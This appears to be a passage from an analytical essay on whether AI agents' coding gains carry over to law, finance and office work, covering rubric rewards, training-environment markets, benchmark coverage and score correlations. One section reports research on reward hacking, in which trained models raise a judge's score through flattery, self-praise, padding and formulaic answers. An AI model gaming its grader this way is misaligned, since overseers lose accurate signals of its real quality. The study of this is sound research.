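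Ho's remaining explanation is reliability, which affects software as much as email. He estimates that requiring 99 percent success instead of 50 shortens the horizon about a hundredfold. By that rule, Claude Mythos Preview's sixteen hours would shrink to about ten minutes, although METR has too little data for firm estimates at such high success rates. Unreliability, rather than anything special about coding, may therefore explain part of the gap between coding scores and everyday usefulness.

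### Rubrics and model judges as rewards

The main reply to the argument from grading is that developers can build graders for other work. Karpathy largely agrees. He told Sequoia that almost everything can become verifiable to some extent, even writing, if a council of language models acts as the judge. That leaves disagreement about how good these substitute graders are.

Developers can simulate an office with a mailbox, files and an accounts database, set a task, and have a program check the result, for example whether an invoice reached the right account. This works for the parts of a job that leave a definite record. For the rest, developers use rubrics and have a language model check each criterion.

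*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual way of turning a rubric into a reward. Each criterion has a weight, which is positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid. An answer earns the size of the weight, ignoring any minus sign, for each criterion it satisfies by including what it should or leaving out what it shouldn't. The reward is the amount earned divided by the total available. For example, a rubric for a question about chest pain might assign 5 to advising emergency care, 3 to asking about medication and −2 to recommending antibiotics. An answer that advises emergency care but mentions neither medication nor antibiotics earns (5 + 2) ÷ 10, or 0.7. Training then uses this reward as it would use one from a test suite.

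Models can game both verifiable rewards and scores from a model judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts explicit rule-breaking under verifiable rewards with the flattery, self-praise and padding that can raise a judge's score. These tactics are harder to detect than rule-breaking because a padded answer may still be reasonable.

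Experiments show that rubric training helps at first and can then do harm. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on medical questions, with the cheap model GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded the trained model's answers to a separate set of hard medical questions. Both judges' scores rose until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from a peak of 31 percent, while the training judge's kept rising to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. Strictness alone would not explain these declines, because a strict judge would have marked the answers down from the start. The researchers acknowledge that the stronger judge's errors might have changed as the answers did, but the answers had also become more alike and more formulaic. A criterion such as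 "well-organized" recurs across many questions, and a model can satisfy it every time by opening with a tidy summary.

The proposed remedy ignores a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always raises the score. On the science questions, this reduced the fall in score from 21.5 points to between 16 and 18 and barely changed the peak. Stopping training early would have preserved most of the same gain, if the developer had a stronger judge to help decide when to stop.

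A better training judge helps more. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how often a panel of three frontier models unanimously rejected the credit that a training judge gave a model for newly meeting a criterion. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of rejected credits rose during training from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not grow. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, such as giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

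A better judge can still be affordable. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 costs 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini. If one grading by the cheap judge costs one cent in the invented example above, 80,000 gradings by the expensive judge cost $16,000, compared with $8 million for human experts. Price is therefore a weaker reason to treat code as special than it was when people were the only alternative to a test suite.

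Rubric quality is a more serious obstacle. Even after training with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The researchers suspect this is because most criteria reward an answer for containing something, which encourages long answers with many claims, but their evidence is only correlational. They studied small models answering single questions, and an agent that produces a spreadsheet or a contract gives a judge more to check. But a stronger judge applying the same rubric will miss the same things, so someone who knows the field has to find and add what the rubric leaves out.

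## Two further views: breadth bought domain by domain, and software as the route to the rest

Developers already pay experts to supply that knowledge. Lawyers, doctors and bankers write tasks and grading criteria, and startups build imitation offices where agents can practise. This spending suggests that progress outside software may come from developers paying for improvements in each domain separately, rather than from transfer. Another view is that transfer matters little, because agents that can do software engineering and AI research could produce whatever the other domains need.

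### Deep and contingent worlds

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham describes two worlds we might be living in. In the deep world, a single underlying ability governs how well a model does at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only raise that one ability, and doing so makes the model better at everything. In the contingent world, models have many separate abilities, and each needs its own work. Developers work on all these abilities because customers want models that can do many things.

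The history of AI has examples of both. AlphaGo played Go better than any human and could do nothing else. Later, language models trained only to predict text began to beat programs built for particular language tasks.

Benchmark tables look much the same in either world. Google's table for Gemini 3 showed the model leading on 19 diverse benchmarks, and a little algebra shows why such a table can't settle the matter. Suppose that in the deep world a model's score on benchmark i is

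score_i = a_i + b_i · g

where g is the model's general ability, a_i is a baseline and b_i is how strongly the benchmark responds to ability. In the contingent world, a separate ability x_i takes the place of g. But suppose also that every developer divides its training budget B among domains in the same proportions, with a share k_i for each, and that each ability grows with the money spent on it. Then x_i = k_i · B, and

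score_i = a_i + (b_i · k_i) · B

Each formula contains only one quantity that differs between models, g in the first and B in the second, so in both worlds all the scores rise together. The two worlds would produce different patterns of scores only if a developer divided its budget in an unusual way. Burnham thinks Anthropic did so by concentrating on agentic coding, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He counts this as slight evidence for the contingent world.

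The distinction matters most if investment slows. Burnham doubts that there is any limit in principle to how many kinds of task developers can add to training, so even in the contingent world, models should keep improving across many fields while funding lasts. But developers would have to pay for every percentage point on every benchmark. Budget cuts would slow progress in the deep world too, since larger models cost more to train. In the contingent world, they would probably also make progress more uneven, because developers would drop the fields with the fewest paying customers and gains in code would not make up for the lost progress there.

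### The market for training environments

A training environment is a simulated workplace with tasks for an agent to do. Each task has an instruction and a grader, as in an agent benchmark. Barber and Denain, who gathered the views of 18 people in the business for Epoch AI, give the example of a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, the system finance professionals use to look up market data. The agent has to find the five-year growth rates of a list of companies, and the grader compares its figures with the correct ones. A copy of Excel might support hundreds of tasks.

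*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that more than 35 startups were selling environments by January 2026. (Patel is Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, not the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel.) Older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge also sell them. Developers build some in-house too, which avoids paying the supplier's margin and keeps their training priorities secret.

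The computing needed to train on a task can cost more than the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts per task, with each attempt using 500,000 tokens (fragments of text) at $15 per million. That comes to $480 per task, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task five times. Mechanize sells training environments, so it has an interest in persuading buyers that cheap tasks waste money.

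| Item | Reported cost | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of a website | About $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One of Barber and Denain's interviewees |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| One especially complex software task | Up to $20,000, but rarely | Barber and Denain |
| Computing to train on one task | About $2,400 | Mechanize |

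Exclusive rights to an environment cost four or five times as much as shared use. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Whether the company spent the money is not public. There are firmer figures for Mercor's revenue. Financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* put its gross revenue at $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70 percent more than in all of 2025. About 91 percent came from companies that make foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind AI products.

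In finance, OpenAI paid more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models, El Chmouri reported in *OpenAI looks to replace the drudgery of junior bankers' workload* (2025). A year later, Shao reported in *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (2026) that Halluminate, which builds environments only for finance, claimed four of the top five closed-source American labs as paying customers and annualized revenue above the mid-eight figures (tens of millions of dollars).

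Halluminate looks for financial tasks that models fail and builds training around the failures. In one task from its benchmark, the agent receives 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, and must revise a contract document while the terms of the deal keep changing. Jerry Wu, the chief executive, estimates that the company's environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful to frontier models. Over two years, that would be an eightfold to sixteenfold increase. Costs need not rise as quickly, but if Wu is even roughly right, continued progress in one field requires continued spending.

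Law and medicine follow a similar pattern, though there are fewer figures. Recruiters offered civil rights attorneys up to $400 an hour to help train models, compared with up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. In medicine, Kourabi and Patel describe engineers building imitation health-record software while doctors help define the tasks. The Information reports that developers are teaching models to use Cerner's health-record apps, as well as Salesforce and the customer-support program Zendesk.

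Office software has attracted some of the fastest-growing companies. Fleet, which sells copies of popular apps, went from $1 million in annualized revenue to more than $60 million in under a year, one unnamed source told The Information. Deeptune described its products to Fortune (2026) as "flight simulators for AI doing work across the economy". Foody (2026), Mercor's chief executive, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor has since bought Deeptune, whose team spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications. In the same piece, he announced a $750 million investment that valued Mercor at $20 billion.

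None of these totals isolates spending on work outside software. Mercor's revenue covers many kinds of expert work, and Kourabi and Patel judged in January 2026 that coding environments were still the most in demand.

### Why developers might pay even if skills transfer

Burnham considers this spending stronger evidence for the contingent world than anything in the benchmark scores. Dwarkesh Patel drew the same inference from paid practice on Excel. Suppliers also report that transfer is limited. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), Chetan Rane of the data company Scale AI said that reinforcement learning produces some generalization but has "fundamental limitations". He also sees developers diverging, with some concentrating on code and others on business customers or consumers. Foody says that no model inherently knows how a particular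 company does a task. Both men sell products meant to address these limits, so their claims deserve some skepticism, though Rane presumably sees much of what his company's customers order.

Burnham points out that developers could be buying all this even if reinforcement learning generalizes very well. One reason is that environments cost little compared with computing. Barber and Denain compare Anthropic's $1 billion with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Even allowing for the companies' difference in size, a developer that spends so much on computing would want good tasks to use it on, and a modest improvement in a valuable field would justify the price of the environments.

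Developers' spending on specific domains may also produce general gains. OpenAI pools data from its separate programs and uses it in an intermediate stage of training, which Kourabi and Patel say improves performance across domains. One researcher told Barber and Denain that tasks should resemble one another and draw on common skills, which suggests that practice on one task can help with another.

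A more informative measure would be how much training each additional field requires. In the deep world, a developer that had already covered finance and law should need fewer tasks to reach a given standard in insurance than one that started with insurance. In the contingent world, it would need about as many. Total spending can't distinguish these cases, because it also rises when developers add fields or aim for higher standards.

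### Software as the route to other domains

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI needs to automate only AI research, not everything. He described a researcher's job as reading papers, thinking of ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results, all on a computer. He thought automated researchers might make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less, and that their successors could then take on robotics and research in other fields. The scenario *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows the same order, with AI automating coding first, then AI research, then nearly everything else.

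On this view, a coding agent that is hopeless at law today could still help build a system that is good at it, so the agent's current weakness should neither reassure nor disappoint anyone. AI companies have plans of this kind. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI aims to have autonomous AI researchers by March 2028, and that Anthropic expects systems like Claude to make breakthroughs on their own in 2027 that would otherwise take years. They add that reaching these goals will itself require a lot of data and carefully chosen tasks.

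Automated researchers could help other domains either by producing training environments faster or by inventing a way of learning that needs far fewer examples.

Coding tasks can already be produced automatically because code repositories contain repaired faults and tests that check the repairs, whereas a law firm's files contain no such tests. SWE-rebench, a public collection of coding tasks, began with about 450,000 proposed changes to public repositories. A language model wrote installation instructions for each candidate, and a program discarded any whose tests did not confirm the repair, which left 21,336 tasks.

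Agents could more easily take over copying websites, which is ordinary software engineering, but that would save little money. OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies, and at $20,000 each, 300 would cost only $6 million. Barber and Denain's interviewees said the hard part was increasing the number of tasks without losing quality, and that writing a good task takes knowledge of the field more than skill in machine learning. One complained that people were already using AI to churn out buggy website copies that were useless for training.

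The remaining human work limits how much faster programming can help. If programming takes up a share p of the time needed to prepare training for a new field, and agents do it s times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s)

With p at one half, even instant programming only doubles the pace. Collecting examples and consulting experts take up the rest.

Some of that work also depends on other people's permission. Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over its shopping agent and blocked most agents from its site, and Google has tightened limits on automated copying from products such as Gmail. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the outside world limits the speed of AI development, because some knowledge comes only from using a system in real organizations, where mistakes can hurt people. Faster programming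 can't shorten a clinical trial by much, for example.

A new way of learning would get around many of these obstacles, since a system that learned as quickly as a good trainee wouldn't need thousands of graded tasks. In a December 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers would discover one. He asks how a researcher without a child's basic ability to learn from experience would solve a problem that humans have failed to solve for decades. His objection isn't decisive, because researchers do sometimes build things that surpass them, but it shows that the plan depends on the skills developers can train now being enough to discover how to train this ability.

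Experiments are another constraint, because testing a new training method means training models with it, and the agents would have to share a limited supply of chips. Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers would waste less computing power by making fewer errors and learning more from small trials. That seems likely to help, but some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and finding out which requires an expensive training run.

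AI research is also only partly easy to grade. A program can time how long it takes to train a small model to a set standard, and developers already use such contests as environments. But a program can't determine which question is worth a month of work. METR's staff didn't find the evaluations that models designed useful, and OpenAI's agents still often fail on the company's own research tasks. If research judgment is as hard to train as business judgment, the software route still depends on training a skill that is hard to grade, which it was meant to avoid.

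### What each view predicts for an unfamiliar task

To distinguish the deep world from the contingent one, Burnham suggests checking whether the models that lead on other benchmarks also lead on an unusual one that no developer has trained on. Such a benchmark is hard to choose because outsiders don't know what developers have trained on. He also suspects that benchmarks on which top models do badly attract more attention, so the well-known examples may give too bleak a picture.

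Suppose an agent must decide which repairs to a church's organ should come first, using the church's letters, photographs and accounts. Organ builders supply the reference answers, and the agent can read everything without writing code. The four views lead to different expectations.

| View | First results | What would raise the score | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding progress reflects general ability | The best coding models lead clearly, provided they know the basic facts about organs | Any training that improves long tasks, including training on code | Strong coding models do no better than weak ones |
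| Coding is a special case | Poor, even from excellent coding models | Records of how organ builders decide, and a reliable way to grade the decisions | Scores climb along with coding scores although nobody has supplied either |
| Developers buy breadth domain by domain | Poor, unless a developer has paid for training on something similar | Paying for such training, which helps only that developer's models | Models whose developers bought nothing similar improve just as much |
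| Software is the route to the rest | No firm prediction, and poor results would be no surprise | Automated AI research, after a delay | Agents take over most AI research and the score barely moves |

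## How far agent testing and use are concentrated in software

There are plenty of tests for checking such predictions in programming, but very few in most other professions. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford measured this imbalance in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026). They compared 43 agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks, with the 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, the US government's catalogue of what people do at work.

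### Matching tasks to occupations

Wang and colleagues built two classifications from O\*NET. One sorts work by domain, from 23 job families, such as business and financial operations, down through occupations to single duties, such as preparing journal entries. The other sorts work by skill, meaning the kind of activity involved, into four broad categories (taking in information, mental processes, interacting with others, and work output), which divide into 41 finer activities.

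The researchers included benchmarks that place agents in an interactive environment, such as a browser or desktop, and have at least some tasks that resemble real work. GPT-5 read each task's instruction and listed every domain and skill the task involved. Checking how a company has categorised its expenses, for example, belongs to both finance and office administration. To save money, the researchers sampled tasks from the larger benchmarks in small batches until new batches added few new domains or skills. The final sample had 10,288 tasks and 19,179 domain labels.

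Computing and mathematics received 8,622 of those labels, about 45 percent, according to the chart reproduced in The Decoder's *AI agent benchmarks obsess over coding*. The same chart shows 5.2 million workers in that field, compared with 18.2 million in office and administrative support. Wang and colleagues put computing at 7.6 percent of US employment. That looks too high, since 5.2 million is 7.6 percent of only 68 million people, less than half the American workforce. Anthropic (2026) gives 4 percent for the same group of occupations in its June 2026 Economic Index. Computing's share of the labels is about six or eleven times its share of jobs, depending on which figure is right.

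Pay doesn't explain the difference. Even if people in computing earned twice as much as everyone else on average, they would receive only 8 to 14 percent of all pay. When Wang and colleagues multiplied the number of workers in each field by their salaries, management had the highest total pay, yet it received 1.4 percent of the labels. Architecture and engineering received 0.7 percent, and law 0.3 percent, or roughly 58 labels. Wang and colleagues class most of the work in these fields as digital: 88 percent in management, 71 percent in architecture and engineering, and 70 percent in law.

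The benchmarks also test a narrow range of skills. Most of the skill labels were for "getting information" and "working with computers", which Wang and colleagues say account for less than 5 percent of employment. That figure is weak evidence of narrowness, because an average pair of the 41 activities would account for about 5 percent. The gaps in interpersonal work are stronger evidence, since no task involved guiding subordinates or developing teams, although many jobs include such activities.

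### What could bias the mapping

The 45 percent figure probably overstates how much of the testing is programming. If each task counted at most once towards a field, GPT-5 labelled 84 percent of the sampled tasks as computing. But the eight benchmarks that the study classes as software engineering supply only a quarter of the sample. Adding the eight science benchmarks, many of which involve programming, brings the total to 37 percent. GPT-5 therefore seems to have labelled a good deal of ordinary computer use, such as finding things on websites, as computing work. Human annotators agreed with its labels about 90 percent of the time, but they were checking labels it had already assigned, which makes it easy to accept a plausible but wrong one.

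The shares also depend on how the tasks were sampled. Three benchmarks hold two thirds of the 72,342 tasks but make up only 14 percent of the sample, because the researchers took at most a few hundred tasks from most large benchmarks. This is sensible, since thousands of near-identical shopping tasks would otherwise dominate the sample, but the percentages describe only that sample and would change under a different sampling rule. They also don't account for a benchmark's influence. The 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a software repair test that developers have quoted for years, count the same as 300 tasks from a benchmark that few people use. Weighting by influence might well increase software's share.

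The choice of benchmarks leaves out some testing. Wang and colleagues excluded single-step tests, which they acknowledge already cover many of the fields that agent benchmarks neglect. They also could not include developers' private tests or the training environments that companies such as Halluminate sell for finance. Several public benchmarks of professional work have appeared since the study. Even so, legal and management tasks are probably scarce in the benchmarks they examined, because GPT-5 could give a task as many labels as it needed and still rarely used those two.

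### Autonomy and task complexity

Wang and colleagues also estimated how complex a task agents can finish without help. They grouped the actions in logs of agents' runs into steps that each have a purpose, and grouped those steps into larger ones. For example, several clicks might become "adjust title fonts and sizes", which combines with "switch between color themes" to form "edit layout and theme". A task's complexity is the number of smallest steps it contains, so editing the layout and theme has a complexity of two, and creating and checking a PDF form with calculated tax credits has a complexity of 12.

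An agent's autonomy is the highest task complexity at which its success rate reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose an agent succeeds on 95 percent of tasks at complexity one, 88 percent at two and 70 percent at three. With a threshold of 80 percent, its autonomy is two.

The researchers counted steps instead of using METR's method of timing people, because the time a task takes also depends on how skilled the people are. But their method has a similar weakness: the steps come from what an agent did, so a confused agent that takes a detour can make a simple task look complex. As a check, they had a language model compare tasks at neighbouring levels, and it judged the higher-level task to be more complex in 82.6 percent of pairs.

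Even in software, success rates fell sharply as complexity rose. Agents managed more complex tasks in design. They struggled to find information and coordinate with others, particularly in simpler tasks. In most fields other than computing, business and office work, almost no task had a complexity above six, so the logs can't show how agents would handle longer work there. The fields are also hard to compare because the benchmarks tested different models in different harnesses.

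### Who uses agents, and for what

OpenAI's Codex is now a tool for office work as well as code, but most of its users are still developers. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), who all work for OpenAI or did the research as its paid contractors, studied its use up to June 2026. They used a program to label each request, then gave each user their most frequent label. About 67 percent of users with business accounts and 59 percent of those with personal accounts received one of the developer labels. Product and project managers make up 7 percent of business users, and students and academics make up 7 percent of personal users. People doing legal or policy work make up 0.6 percent of each group.

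The labels describe what people ask for and may not match their jobs. A lawyer who mostly uses Codex to build a website counts as a developer, so the figures may understate how many people outside software use it. Each user gets only one label, so the figures may also understate how much programmers use it for other things.

The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and it grew fastest among non-developers. Non-developers started from a much smaller base, so they could still be a minority.

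Requests have also become larger. The share of personal users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent in May 2026. For requests that would take at least an hour, the share rose from 35.4 to 70.2 percent. A language model estimated these times from the text of the requests, and the figures don't measure whether Codex finished the work. Because they count anyone who sent even one long request, they also rise when people use Codex more. If one request in a thousand would take eight hours or more, someone who sends 20 requests has a 2 percent chance of sending one, and someone who sends 300 has a 26 percent chance. Few people are likely to have increased their use fifteenfold, but heavier use probably explains part of the rise. The figures also combine software with everything else, so they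 aren't evidence that people delegate day-long tasks in other fields.

Anthropic's figures for software's share of agent use vary a great deal depending on what it counts. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that software engineering accounted for nearly 50 percent of 998,481 tool calls on the company's public API, the service through which other companies use its models. No other field accounted for more than a few percent. These data, from late 2025 and early 2026, remain Anthropic's most direct measure of what agents do across its customers' products.

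Counting tool calls overstates software's share of agent use, as Anthropic acknowledges, because coding agents edit and test files repeatedly. Suppose a coding job takes 100 calls and an invoicing job takes 10. If each kind of work accounts for half the calls, only one job in eleven is coding. The mix of work on each product also changes as people move between products. In the March 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) describes coding work moving from its chat service to the API as people adopted Claude Code.

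In June, Anthropic reported that computing occupations accounted for roughly 30 percent of all Claude use, including ordinary conversations. Code was the main output of about a sixth of conversations in its chat service and in Cowork, its agent for office work. In July the company said that more than 90 percent of Cowork use was unrelated to software development, according to Collab365's *Anthropic says most Claude Cowork use is business work not coding* (2026). Business operations and content creation made up about half.

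| Product | What the figure counts | Share that is software |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, business accounts | Users, by their most common kind of request | About 67% |
| Codex, personal accounts | Users, by their most common kind of request | About 59% |
| Anthropic's public API | Tool calls | Nearly 50% |
| All Claude products | Use that matches computing occupations | Roughly 30% |
| Claude chat and Cowork | Conversations whose main output is code | About 17% |
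| Cowork alone | Use for software development | Less than 10% |

Much of this variation comes from what each product is for. Programmers choose Codex and Claude Code, while Anthropic offers Cowork to people who want help with documents and spreadsheets, so a high software share for Codex and a low one for Cowork are unsurprising.

### Why testing and use might be concentrated

Concentrated testing leaves a lot of uncertainty about how well agents perform in other fields. If an agent passed half of 58 legal tasks, sampling error alone would leave its true success rate anywhere between about 37 and 63 percent. With 8,622 tasks, the margin would be about one point either way. The legal tasks would also have to cover short and long work in many kinds of practice, leaving only a few of each. The shortage of tests is not evidence that agents fail at law. Wang and colleagues think benchmark designers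 favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check, which designers would do however well agents handled legal work.

A lack of tests may eventually make agents worse, because developers use benchmarks to decide what to train. Agents will fall behind in fields without benchmarks if their skills don't carry over from code. If those skills do carry over, agents may have improved at legal work without anyone measuring it.

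People's use of agents is better evidence of the agents' skill, because people tend to give up on tools that waste their time. But people also use agents mainly for software for other reasons, one being that programmers were the first to build and use them. Other workers can follow quickly, as they did at OpenAI. In departments such as legal and recruiting, Codex produced almost none of the staff's AI output in January 2026, about 20 percent by early April and about 75 percent a month later. Among OpenAI's business customers, Codex produced an average of 1.9 percent of AI output for legal staff and 26.8 percent for engineers.

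Johnston and colleagues argue that if adoption depended only on what the models can do, it would look similar wherever the same model was available. That is a good reason not to treat low use as proof of low ability. But OpenAI is an unusual employer. It puts no limit on its staff's use of AI, ran training sessions on Codex, and was improving its tools throughout those months.

How easily mistakes can be undone also matters. A programmer can undo a bad change before customers see it, which isn't possible with an email that has already reached a client. Only 0.8 percent of the tool calls Anthropic examined appeared to be irreversible. People may be keeping agents away from irreversible actions, but the figure would be low anyway because so much of the sample is coding.

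How easily work can be checked may affect where agents are used as well as how they are trained. Anthropic suggests that people may be slower to trust agents in law, medicine or finance because the work is harder to check. For example, a law firm might avoid an agent that is usually right if finding its occasional errors would take a lawyer as long as doing the work.

Agents may also be worse at other work, and none of these figures rules that out. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to give the same agents work in several fields and have experts judge the results, however long the judging took.

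Wide use doesn't prove success either, since people may largely rewrite the first drafts they get from Cowork. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) offers somewhat stronger evidence from inside the company. As agents spread, Anthropic closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts, and individual employees produced more as they adopted new tools. But demand for Anthropic's products was also growing very fast, which could have raised sales per person even without better agents.

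## Whether coding scores predict scores in other domains

Few benchmarks test agents in law or management, so it would help if a model's coding score roughly predicted its performance there. Researchers can test for this relationship, called predictive transfer, without training any models, by comparing the scores of many existing models across many benchmarks. The models that lead at coding generally lead on the other benchmarks too. But these models also differ in age, size and cost, and those differences could produce much of the agreement even if coding had nothing to do with the other skills.

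### How closely benchmarks agree

A correlation describes how closely two sets of scores move together, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (not at all) to −1 (in opposite directions). Rank correlation ignores the scores themselves and compares the order in which two benchmarks place the models. If n models have taken both benchmarks, and d is the difference between a model's two places, the rank correlation is

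ρ = 1 − 6 · Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose a coding benchmark ranks five models, and an office benchmark ranks them in the same order except that the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. Four models have moved by one place each, so the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/120, or 0.8. If instead the third-best coder comes first at office work and the top two each drop a place, Σd² is 6 and the correlation is 0.7.

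Epoch AI sorted 15 benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, then compared how they ranked models. It used ranks because scores bunch together near the top of an easy benchmark, so a model can improve a lot on a hard test but barely move on an easy one. The median rank correlation was 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. On these figures, a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on a benchmark from another category nearly as well as on one from the same category.

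Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12 percent of the time. The median is less affected by chance, because 15 benchmarks make 105 pairs. A more serious limitation is that none of the three named categories is office work, so the 0.68 mostly measures whether models that are good at coding are also good at mathematics and puzzles.

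### One large component and a small one

Principal component analysis summarises many correlations at once. It puts all the benchmarks on a common scale and looks for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation among models. This sum is the first component. The second component is the weighted sum that captures the most of what remains, and so on. If p benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the first component captures this share of the variation:

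(1 + (p − 1) · r) / p

The first principal component of twelve benchmarks would account for one twelfth of the variation in scores if the benchmarks were uncorrelated, and 81 percent if every pair correlated at 0.79. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 among twelve benchmarks and a first component that accounted for 79 percent of the variation, close to the 81 percent expected from the correlation alone. A large first component therefore reflects the high average correlation and is not separate evidence of a general ability.

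In Burnham's analysis for Epoch AI, the first component explained about half the variation in benchmark scores. Its weights were all positive and similar in size. The table gives the weights for the coding benchmarks and some others.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight on first component |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 0.30 |
| Aider polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 0.29 |
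| OTIS Mock AIME | Competition mathematics | 0.28 |
| WeirdML | Unusual machine-learning code | 0.26 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in repositories | 0.23 |
| GSO | Making software run faster | 0.22 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 0.19 |

Science questions have more weight in this component than repository repairs do, which is some evidence against the view that coding is the best single indicator of general progress.

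Burnham compared the sizes of the components with those from random data of the same shape to judge how many were meaningful. The first was far larger than chance would produce, and the second was borderline. The second component's largest positive weights are on The Agent Company (a simulated workplace), two tests of computer use and a set of tasks in the video game Factorio. Its largest negative weights are on two vision tests and FrontierMath Tier 4. Burnham first interpreted the component as being good at agentic tasks and bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague then looked at the models and said that it reflected whether a model was Claude. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all Claude models from 2024 and 2025, and GPT-5 was at the other end.

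None of the seven benchmarks with the largest weights tests repository repair, so the component doesn't establish the apparent link between Anthropic's emphasis on coding and success at office and computer tasks. Claude models were weaker at mathematics than their overall level would suggest, but they could still be quite good at it. A second component has to be uncorrelated with the first, so if the first counts every benchmark positively, the second must count some of them negatively.

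### One capability or four

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI builds from 41 benchmarks, assumes a single dimension from the start. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula at its core:

predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b · (C_m − D_b)))

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. If α_b · (C_m − D_b) is 2, it should score 88 percent. C_m is the only quantity that describes the model, so the formula cannot represent a model that is ahead in software and behind in law. It would assign such a model a capability somewhere in between, and would predict too low a score in software and too high a score in law. Burnham reports that the predictions match actual scores very well, although the 41 benchmarks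 include few tests of professional work.

Epoch also calculates versions of the index for software and mathematics. For each field, it keeps the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes fixed and re-estimates a model's capability using only the benchmarks in that field. A model with a general index of 155 and a software index of 160 does as well on software as a typical model with a general index of 160. These versions can show that a model is unusually good at one field, but not whether software is improving faster than mathematics, because the method makes every version rise at the same overall pace.

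Researchers have also described each model by four abilities instead of one, adding human test-takers to the data. The four abilities were abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, agentic work and an older kind of question answering. SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test of repository repair, and the Remote Labor Index, a test of freelance projects, both help define the agentic ability. Using four abilities predicted scores left out of the fit much better than using one.

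This suggests that software belongs with other long tasks, but the evidence for these particular abilities is thin. Only 6 percent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. Repeated runs found the same four abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family tends to improve on the last. One dimension was also insufficient partly because the test-takers included people. Average humans solve visual puzzles that many models fail and do badly on science questions that models answer easily, so some of the extra dimensions describe how humans differ from models rather than how models differ from one another.

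### How release dates create correlations

Later models are better than earlier ones at almost everything, and this alone can make unrelated skills appear to go together. Suppose a model's coding score and its legal score each equal its release date (on some suitable scale) plus independent noise with a variance of 1. If the release dates have a variance of v, the two scores have a covariance of v and each has a variance of v + 1. Their correlation is therefore

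v / (v + 1)

If v is 9, as it might be for a collection of models that spans many years, the correlation is 0.9. It falls to 0.2 if v is 0.25, as it might be among models from the same few months. The skills are the same in both cases, and knowing that a model is good at coding for its age does not help predict how well it does legal work.

Epoch's collection has this problem because its data on METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and almost any benchmark would rank those two models the same way. Epoch AI says in a summary of the analysis that such wide ranges help explain the high correlations for time horizons and FrontierMath, on which current models differ. The shared trend may be enough to predict whether the models of 2028 will beat today's at legal work, but it doesn't help someone choose between two current models or work out what a sudden jump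 in coding implies for other fields.

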